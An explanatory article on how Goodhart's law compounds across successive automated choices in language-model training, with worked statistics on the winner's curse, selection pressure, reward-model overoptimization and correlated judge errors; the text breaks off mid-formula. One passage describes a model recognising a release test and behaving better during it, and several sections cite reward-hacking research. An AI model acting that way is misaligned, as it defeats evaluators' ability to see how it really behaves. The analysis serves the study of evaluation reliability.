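# Goodhart's Law across Successive Automated Choices in AI Training

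## The four choices and the scores that make them

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next one, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Later rounds of training teach the resulting base model to follow instructions. Developers still have to decide what text to use, how much to adjust the weights at each step, when to stop and which of several results to release. They usually try some options, score each one and keep the one that scores best.

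Goodhart's law is a warning about that habit. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, which OpenAI quotes in a GPT-3-era post, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most discussions of the law concern one measure and one decision, but a modern AI model is the product of a chain of decisions, many of them automatic.

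The *target* is what the developer wants from the model but cannot measure directly or easily, such as being useful to people who write software. (In the slogan, "target" means the number people try to hit.) A *proxy metric* is a score used in place of the target. A *stage* is a point in the pipeline where a person or a script picks one *candidate* from several. *Selection pressure* is how strongly that choice shifts the result away from a random draw.

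### The pipeline in order

The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about how it builds its Olmo models, which makes them a convenient guide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on roughly 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of about 9 trillion. Web pages made up 76% of the tokens used, academic PDFs 14%, code 7% and mathematical web pages under 3%. These proportions, called the data mixture, came largely from an automatic search. The search ranked candidate mixtures by how well small models trained on them were predicted to do on a suite of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

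The next choice is the hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes before a run. The learning rate controls how far each error moves the weights, and the batch size is how many examples the model sees between weight updates. For the first round of instruction training on their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a wider sweep of 26 runs over four settings, in an attempt to get a rival fine-tuning method to work on Rust programming. A sweep can only select the best of the runs it contains, and that run may still be worse than the starting model. The best of these 26 scored 41.4%, while the starting model scored 46.2%.

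A training run also produces checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different moments, and their scores vary. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a clean way to choose among them. Each run saved 16 checkpoints, and each checkpoint played 96 development games eight times. Only the checkpoint with the highest success rate went on to play 134 separate test games. Those test games are a holdout, data not used in training or in any choice.

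Developers often work more loosely than that. Many now average the weights of several checkpoints and treat the results as further candidates. For the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the team compared 22 such merges with the checkpoint it had already selected, using the same benchmark software that had selected it. The team kept the old checkpoint, which scored 77.39 on English accuracy against 77.28 for the best uniform merge. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers tried merging over three window lengths, tracked the results on 12 benchmarks, and used a merge as their final base model. In *Trajectory Soup* (2026), the same validation signal ranks the checkpoints and picks the reported setting. The paper acknowledges that the selection signal and the reported score therefore "are not fully independent".

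An AI model can also make the choice. In one run from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro directed the training. It merged two models, and the result solved 12 of 50 validation tasks. It then tried two other merges, which solved 10 and 5, and kept the first merge.

The last choice is which model to release. There are few candidates, perhaps a new model and the one already in service. The evidence is more varied and includes a final round of benchmarks, user ratings, and release tests, which are evaluations a model must pass before deployment. Ettinger and colleagues used 43 tasks to make decisions about the base model but held back four other benchmarks, which they did not run on it until after release. Few developers are that strict, and a model can be released with a fault that users notice within days, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was in 2025.

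| Stage | Candidates | Usual proxy metric | Number compared | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Proportions of web text, code, mathematics and so on | Loss or benchmark score that small models predict | Dozens to hundreds trained, many more scored by formula | A large model with broad ability |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data | Benchmark or validation score after a run | 4 to 26 in the cases above | A run that makes the most of its data |
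| Checkpoint | Saved copies and averages of them | Validation score or average over a benchmark suite | 3 to 22 in the cases above | The version that does best on tasks nobody tested |
| Release | Finished models, or the new one against the old | Final benchmarks, user ratings, release tests | A few | A model that serves its users well and safely |

### Choosing a mixture with a swarm of small models

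The first stage best shows how many steps can separate a score from its target. Training a full-size model on every plausible data mixture would be too expensive, so developers test mixtures on small models. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of about a million parameters each, every one on a different random mixture of 17 text sources. They recorded each model's loss (its prediction error, so lower is better) on a body of web text, then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture. Scoring a million mixtures with it took under ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predictions and trained a billion-parameter model on the result. It beat all 64 models of the same size that they had trained on other mixtures.

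All of this depends on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, which is that if mixture A beats mixture B in a tiny model, it will also do so in a big one. In their test, the ranks predicted from the tiny models had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranks of the billion-parameter models (1 would be perfect agreement).

In *Olmix*, the mixing method behind Olmo 3, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) got weaker results at that size. Their million-parameter models reached a rank correlation of only 0.73 with billion-parameter ones, and they needed 30 million parameters to reach 0.896. Part of the disagreement may come from how model size was counted, since they found that the "1M" models in the public RegMix code were closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their tests.

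Their procedure has the same three steps, with more care at each. For $m$ sources of text they recommend at least $3(m+1)$ small models, so 75 for 24 sources. They then fit one curve per benchmark task, $\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i^\top p)$, where $p$ is the list of proportions and $c_i$ and $A_i$ are numbers fitted to the small models' results. The score is bits per byte, a measure of how surprising the model finds the correct answer (again, lower is better). Finally a solver looks for the mixture that minimises

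$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_i(p) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

over the $n$ tasks, subject to a cap on how often any source may repeat. The second term is a penalty for straying from $p_0$, the proportions in which the text naturally occurs.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of removing the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the solver found the mixture with the lowest predicted score, but the billion-parameter model trained on it was worse than one trained on a mixture from $\lambda = 0.05$, which had a higher predicted score. They attribute this to noise in the regression and in the step from small models to large ones. This is Goodhart's law within a single stage, and optimising the proxy a little less helped.

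Data sources also change while a model is in development, and searching for a new mixture from scratch each time takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues therefore freeze the old ratios among the unchanged sources and search only over the rest. Over five updates, this kept 95% of the gain from full recomputation with 74% fewer small runs. This is a good trade-off, but every later candidate mixture includes ratios chosen in an earlier search.

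### How far small rankings carry

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small experiments pick the right training data. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. They then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that gave better results in small models also did so in billion-parameter models. At 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, so the small models gave the wrong ranking for roughly 60 of the 300 pairs. Eight methods that extrapolate a trend across several sizes did no better with the same amount of compute.

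Results on individual benchmarks varied widely around the average. One set of easy science questions gave usable rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the full computing budget, while common mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance. Rankings from two programming benchmarks went from near chance to 80% correct once Magnusson and colleagues scored the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it got the answer right. The 80% figure covers all pairs, including lopsided ones. A developer choosing among the best few texts faces closer comparisons, where the error rate is probably higher, though a mistake there also matters less.

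A more direct approach is to choose data that resembles the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). BETR compares a sample of 10 million web documents with the practice questions of chosen benchmarks, trains a simple classifier to recognise documents similar to those questions, and by default keeps the top tenth of the text. Models trained on this text matched the scores of models trained with a strong standard filter, using about half the compute.

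Among models of 7 billion parameters, the one whose training data matched ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten, with 66.5. On 39 other benchmarks it came third, with 44.2, behind a model whose data matched the 39 (46.4) and one trained on data from the standard filter (46.3). The researchers call this Goodhart's law. The gap is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the 39 benchmarks come from the evaluation suite of the project that built the standard filter and may have favored both rivals. Such an advantage would also be a reason to doubt the benchmarks. The trade-off is clearer when data is matched to a single benchmark. In a shorter training run, a model whose data matched a test of everyday common sense scored 28.7 on the broad knowledge exam MMLU, while one whose data matched MMLU scored 53.0.

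### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

The regressional kind requires only random error in the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, $M = G + \varepsilon$, the candidate with the highest $M$ probably had a lucky error as well as a high $G$, which makes its score overstate $G$. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The AI-directed merges above solved 12 and 10 of 50 tasks. For a model that can solve a fifth of such tasks, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of nearly three tasks, so the winner's two-task lead may be due to luck.

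In the extremal kind, selection leads to conditions where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose the small models favour a mixture with 40% code. Each small Olmo model trains on 3 billion tokens, so 1.2 billion would be code, under 1% of the 137 billion code tokens in the pool. The full run of 6 trillion tokens would have to repeat the same code about 17 times, which would degrade the model. Chen and colleagues cap repetition because no small run could have revealed this problem.

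Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer's intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. A high benchmark score is decent evidence of general ability among models that nobody tuned to the benchmark. Filling the training data with documents that resemble the benchmark raises the score for a reason other than greater general ability, which is a fair reading of the BETR result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the scoring of answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because having more to say increases both length and quality, so choosing by length yields longer answers that are no better.

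The adversarial kind requires another agent with its own aims. In a pipeline, the obvious case is a model that recognises a release test and behaves better during it than it would in use. The 2022 paper left this kind out because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not apply to stronger models.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failures as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount for it, and extremal failures as harder to foresee. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the gap between metric and goal, meaning how often very large errors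 occur, and that long tails favour the strong law.

### Selecting and training

A developer can use a score in two ways. *Selecting* means ranking finished candidates and keeping one, without changing any of them. *Training on a score* means adjusting the weights step by step to raise it, as reinforcement learning does, and this can produce behaviour that no existing candidate had. The four stages here are selections, although the data search is close to training because its solver constructs a mixture that nobody has yet tried.

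The choices differ greatly in how strongly they optimize their scores. OpenAI measures this by KL divergence, the distance between the distributions of results before and after the choice, in units called nats. For the best of $n$ independent samples, it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing among four learning rates therefore applies about 0.6 nats, and choosing among 22 merges applies at most about 2.1 (less in practice, since merges from one run are near-copies of each other). In OpenAI's experiments with GPT-3-era models, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Selection would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats.

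By this measure, every stage in the table appears to apply little selection pressure, but the measure assumes a single choice from a fixed pool, and in training each choice changes the next pool. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a special case of selection pressure because each generation of candidates descends from the winners of the last. A training pipeline works in a similar way. The winning mixture determines which models the hyperparameter sweep compares, the winning settings determine which checkpoints exist, and one of those checkpoints, or something built on it, becomes the candidate for release. This leaves open whether the whole sequence is sound, even if each choice looks sound by its own metric.

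## How far one choice overstates its winner

The winner's curse is easiest to calculate for a single stage, where a developer keeps the best-scoring of 16 candidates. As before, each candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an error, $P = V + \varepsilon$. If $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, their variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

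The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its score is error.

The choice was still worth making, because a random candidate has an expected true value of 0, and even a developer who could see true values directly would get only 1.77 on average. But the developer's estimate of the winner's true value is twice as high as it should be.

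For $n$ candidates, let $m_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (so $m_{16} = 1.77$), and let $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variances of true value and error. Then, measured from the average candidate,

$$\text{score} = m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{true value} = \frac{m_n\,\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{m_n\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}.$$

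A better proxy improves the winner and reduces the overstatement. If the developer uses four times as many test questions, the error variance falls to a quarter. The best of 16 then scores 1.97 and has a true value of 1.58, so the overstatement drops from 1.25 to 0.39.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this problem for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Their simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options with a true value of zero, each estimated with a standard deviation of one. The winner's estimate averages 0.85, and all of that is error. This is the worst case in the formula, where $\sigma_V = 0$. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Checkpoints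 from one training run are often nearly equal in quality, so a larger share of the winner's lead is likely to be luck.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with 16 candidates, this means halving the winning score. If every candidate has the same error variance, the adjustment corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the winner when some candidates were tested on fewer questions than others, because the scores of those candidates need a larger correction. The developer needs a decent estimate of the two variances, and one way to get it is to score the same candidates again on fresh questions.

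### Measuring selection pressure

The simplest measure of selection is the number of bits, $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of candidates. Picking one candidate out of 16 takes four halvings, so it applies 4 bits, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds one more.

The KL divergence for the best of $n$, which the previous section used, comes from a short calculation. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of $n$ draws has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density among winners:

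$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

OpenAI explains the result by comparing it with taking a candidate from the top $1/n$ of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of exactly $\ln n$ nats. The best of $n$ draws falls outside that top $1/n$ about a third of the time, so its divergence is lower, by almost one nat when $n$ is large.

| Candidates | Bits | Divergence (nats) | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
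|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 9 | 5.24 | 4.30 | 2.15 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

The last two columns again assume that true value and error both have a variance of 1. Returns diminish quickly. Going from 16 candidates to 512 takes 32 times as many training runs and adds 0.90 to both the winner's true value and the overstatement.

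Both measures depend only on the number of candidates, not on how much the candidates differ. Nats are also a poor way to compare selection with training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than picking the best of $n$ for a similar effect on the scores. A choice worth 2 nats therefore affects the scores more than a comparison with 10 nats of reinforcement learning would suggest.

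### When more selection does harm

In the table, the winner's true value lags behind its score but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did observe a fall when they studied reward models, which score a language model's answers as a person might. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then took the answer each proxy scored highest out of $n$ and checked its gold score.

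As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it still predicted well. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

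Later work has found similar patterns with other models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the matching curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as the number of sampled answers grows, but it keeps rising under a more pessimistic selection rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and finds that performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $K$ is the divergence. Under this formula, performance stops improving once $K$ passes about $\log M$, and further gains require more comparison data.

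*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including picking the best of $n$. That can't hold for every kind of error, since the true value keeps rising when the errors are independent and normal. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues concluded from their own results that either the errors broke the simple model's assumptions or something besides noise affected the results.

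The assumptions fail when errors are occasionally very large. Suppose values and errors are normal as before, but one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a bug in the scoring software that adds 20 points, whatever its quality. With 16 candidates, the bug seldom appears, and the winner's average true value is 1.23. With 100 candidates, the average is 1.61. With 1,000 candidates, at least one is likely to trigger the bug and win because of it, and the average drops to 0.97.

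A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values, though rare, are much more common than in a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved how the average true value of accepted candidates changes as a developer keeps raising the minimum score for acceptance. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently light tail, this average rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than true value has, the average falls back to that of unselected candidates, because the highest scores come from enormous errors, which carry no information about true value.

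The outcome can be even worse if low-quality candidates tend to have larger errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the distinction between the weak and strong laws to such cases. In the normal case, which they call "benign", the score hardly correlates with true value among candidates with extremely high scores, but all of these candidates are good. In their example of the strong law, true values average 1 and cannot go below 0, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. As the score required for acceptance rises, the average true value of accepted candidates goes to 0. With one choice of parameters in their formula, candidates that score above 20 have an average true value of only about 0.0025. A lighter tail makes the decline faster in this example, because it ties very large errors more closely to very bad candidates.

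There is little evidence about which of these cases describes real proxies. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from a Llama model and found that the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normal. A direct search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is reassuring about tails, but their favourable result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably are not. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

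Their second point may be too pessimistic when a developer makes similar choices repeatedly and can check past winners against a better measure. *Whether or Where?* (2026) does something like this for sampled answers. It examines proxy and true scores together at the top of the range, separates the type of tail from the number of samples at which harm begins, and uses held-out data to set a limit on sampling. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adapts the selection rule, choosing aggressively when the reward scores have a light tail and conservatively when they have a heavy one.

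Most stages of a training pipeline compare few candidates, which gives some protection against rare errors. A developer who compares 20 checkpoints will rarely encounter a one-in-1,000 error. A data-mixture search that scores a million mixtures by formula applies about 20 bits of selection and is much more likely to find one. Benchmarks also have a maximum score, which rules out unlimited errors, but a bounded error can still be harmful, as the scoring bug above was.

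### Measurements at single stages

The best evidence on hyperparameters comes from ordinary machine learning, mostly with models far smaller than an LLM. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs that recorded both the validation score used to guide the search and a separate test score. They count a run as overtuned if its final choice has a worse test score than an earlier choice it abandoned. An inflated validation score alone doesn't count, because the score is used only to rank the settings.

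About 60% of runs showed no overtuning. In about 10% it was severe, meaning the search lost all its progress and ended with a setting worse than the first or default one. These shares exclude runs in which tuning barely improved the test score at any point. Rates varied widely between collections, from almost no overtuning in one to more than half of runs in two others.

Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at 14,400 runs on small datasets and found that longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect levelled off. More data made overtuning rarer, and so did repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data. These results are compatible with the normal model, in which more candidates help on average but a new candidate with a lucky score can still displace a better setting in any single search.

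*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a contest between two equally good language-model systems. Each could try several prompts or configurations on the same 500 questions and report its best score. The true score was always about 59.6%. The best of 3 attempts overstated it by 1.5 points, and the best of 50 by 4.0 points. When both systems had 3 attempts, the first won 48% of the time, about what chance would give. When the first had 50 attempts and the second had 3, the first won 94% of the time.

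The formula for equal candidates would predict somewhat larger overstatements, about 1.9 and 4.9 points, if every error were independent. But all the candidates answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't affect which candidate wins.

The effect was much smaller in real tuning. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winners' scores overstated what the same selection rule would deliver on fresh data by an average of only 0.22 points. The scores were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, but that reference assumed a different rule for choosing the prompt. One likely reason for the small overstatement is that the final prompts differed in real quality or got mostly the same questions right, either of which would reduce the effect of luck on the choice.

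Public leaderboards are closer to the release stage. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the top score on each of 14 benchmarks is overstated, by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks and ranking the models again. The overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Among the full benchmarks and their parts, the two largest corrections were for sets of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

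Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. They calculate that halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks when the leading models are equally good. Extra tasks help more when the models truly differ, as in the example with 16 candidates.

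A developer can also select a winner before publishing anything. Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a developer could test many variants there in private and publish only the best one. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. Some of such a lead can be real, since the variants may differ in quality. The rest is luck, and readers cannot tell from the published ranking how many variants each developer tried.

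## How selection adds up over stages with separate metrics

A developer who takes a model through all four stages makes the kind of choice described above four times in a row. The total effect is easiest to calculate if we assume that the stages' contributions to the finished model add up, that they don't affect one another, and that each stage has its own metric, which scores only that stage's contribution. Real pipelines depart from this additive model, but it gives a first estimate and makes clear which assumptions the estimate depends on.

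### Four stages with 16 candidates each

Suppose the developer compares 16 candidates at each of four stages, and the scores at every stage follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That takes 4 × 16 = 64 candidates, which could combine into 16⁴ = 65,536 different pipelines.

The best of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Picking the best of 16 at each of four stages gives an expected total of 4 × 1.766 = 7.06. Picking at random gives an expected total of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, because the four variances of 1 add up to 4. The selected pipeline is therefore, on average, 7.06 / 2 = 3.53 standard deviations above the mean of random pipelines.

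To see how strong this selection is, one can ask how many finished pipelines the developer would have to compare to do as well. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a close approximation for the average maximum of $N$ normal draws:

$$m_N \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln \ln N + 0.942\right)^4.$$

This reaches 3.53 when $N$ is about 2,830, so comparing 64 candidates, 16 at a time, selects as strongly as picking the best of that many complete pipelines. The best of 64 complete pipelines assembled at random would be only 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.

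The total is no longer small in nats either. Choosing the best of 16 applies 1.84 nats, and the divergences of independent choices add, so four stages apply 7.3 nats and six apply 11. Six stages therefore exceed the 10 or so nats that reinforcement learning typically reached in OpenAI's experiments before it began to do harm. The comparison is loose, partly because stages with separate metrics may push in different directions.

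If contributions simply add, a joint search over all 65,536 combinations would do no better than choosing the best part at each stage. The combinations all consist of the same 64 parts, so the best one contains the best part from each of the four stages, and the developer has already found it. An exhaustive search would therefore also end at 3.53. The best of 65,536 independent draws averages 4.30, but to reach that, the developer would need 65,536 pipelines that share no parts.

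Zuk, in *Selecting Chromosomes for Polygenic Traits*, works through the same problem in genetics. A breeder can either pick one of several source genomes whole or assemble a genome by taking each chromosome from any of them. When the goal is a weighted sum of traits, the breeder can choose each chromosome separately without losing anything. If chromosome $i$ accounts for a share $\alpha_i^2$ of the total variance, choosing by chromosome multiplies the expected gain from picking a whole genome by $\sum_i \alpha_i$. For yeast, whose 16 chromosomes differ in length, Zuk gets a factor of 3.89, compared with 4 for 16 equal chromosomes.

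Four equal stages each have a share of one quarter, so each $\alpha_i$ is one half and the factor is 2, which again gives 2 × 1.766 = 3.53. If the data mixture instead accounts for 70% of the variance and the other three stages for 10% each, the factor drops to 1.79 and the result to 3.15. If the variances are equal but the numbers of candidates are uneven, with 512 mixtures, 4 learning rates, 16 checkpoints and 2 finished models, the result is 3.20.

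All these figures are for scores. If half the variance at each stage is error, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse, the true value of the selected pipeline is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

### A trait that no metric measures

Suppose every stage also contributes to a trait that none of the four metrics measures, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user says. These contributions again have a standard deviation of 1, and each metric has a correlation of 0.3 with the trait. This correlation is weak, with each metric accounting for 9% of the trait's variance.

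A candidate that scores one standard deviation above the mean is on average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in the trait. The winner scores 1.766, so each choice shifts the trait by 0.3 × 1.766 = 0.53. After $K$ stages the total shift is $0.53K$. Random pipelines also vary in the trait, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt K$, so the shift relative to that spread is

$$\frac{0.53\,K}{\sqrt{K}} = 0.53\sqrt{K}.$$

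For four stages this is 2.12 / 2 = 1.06, which places the selected pipeline above about 86% of random ones. For 25 stages it is 13.2 / 5 = 2.65, which places it above 99.6%. The shift of 0.53 at any single stage would be hard to notice because it is well within the ordinary variation between candidates.

Automated research can produce twenty-five choices in a weekend. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an AI coding agent experiment for two days with the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. As a rough illustration, we can treat this as 20 stages with 35 candidates each. The best of 35 averages 2.11 standard deviations above the mean, so a metric with a correlation of 0.3 with an unmeasured trait would shift that trait by 0.3 × 2.11 × √20, or about 2.8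 standard deviations. The agent did not draw independent candidates or choose the best of every 35, so the true figure could be quite different.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer's target, which no metric measures directly either. If half of a metric's variance is true value, its correlation with the target is about 0.71, and 25 stages raise the target by 6.2 standard deviations and the unwanted trait by 2.65. The ratio between the two is the same after one stage as after 25, so adding stages does not by itself worsen the tradeoff. The tradeoff worsens when the benefit levels off before the side effect does, or when the side effect is harmless up to some point and serious beyond it.

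### Shared and unrelated errors

In the calculation above, every metric correlates positively with the trait. Suppose instead that each metric's correlation with the trait is independently 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. Some choices then raise the trait and others lower it, so the expected total shift is 0 and its typical size is $0.53\sqrt K$ instead of $0.53K$. The typical shift is 0.53 times the spread of random pipelines, however many stages there are.

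| Stages | Every metric correlates 0.3 with the trait | Every metric correlates 0.1 | 0.3 or −0.3 at random (typical size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 1.77 | 0.53 |

More generally, if the correlations vary independently around an average $\bar r$ with standard deviation $s$, the standardised shift over $K$ stages with $n$ candidates each is about $m_n(\bar r \sqrt K \pm s)$. Only the contribution from the average correlation grows with the number of stages. Cutting a shared correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 has the same effect as cutting the pipeline from nine stages to one, so shared bias affects the accumulated shift more than the number of stages does.

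The difference is larger for a fault with a fixed threshold. Suppose the trait becomes harmful once it is 5 stage standard deviations above the mean. With 25 stages, about 16% of random pipelines exceed this threshold. If the metrics' errors are unrelated, selection raises that share only to about 18%. If every metric has a correlation of 0.3 with the trait, about 95% of selected pipelines exceed it.

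Separate metrics can share errors if the same people rate the answers, if the tests use the same format, or if AI models do the scoring. There is good evidence that AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

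Models from the same company agreed on more errors, as one would expect, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. A developer who uses one judge at several stages may therefore favour candidates that share the judge's mistakes at each stage.

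Using several judges helps less when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models had unrelated errors, their majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions even if each model was right on only 75%.

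*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The 0.77 correlation probably overstates shared bias, because an event that surprises everyone gives all forecasters an error in the same direction even if their judgment was sound.

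None of these experiments measured how strongly training metrics correlate with a trait such as agreeableness, so the 0.3 in the worked example is still an assumption. But given their results, independence is a poor default assumption, at least where AI models do the scoring.

### Correlated response in breeding

Animal breeders have dealt with this problem for decades. When they select for one trait and another changes with it, they call the change a correlated response. The standard formula, which *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* derives for several traits at once, begins with the same model as the winner's curse. An animal's observed trait is a heritable part plus an environmental effect that its offspring do not inherit. The average change in the next generation is

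$$R = G P^{-1} S,$$

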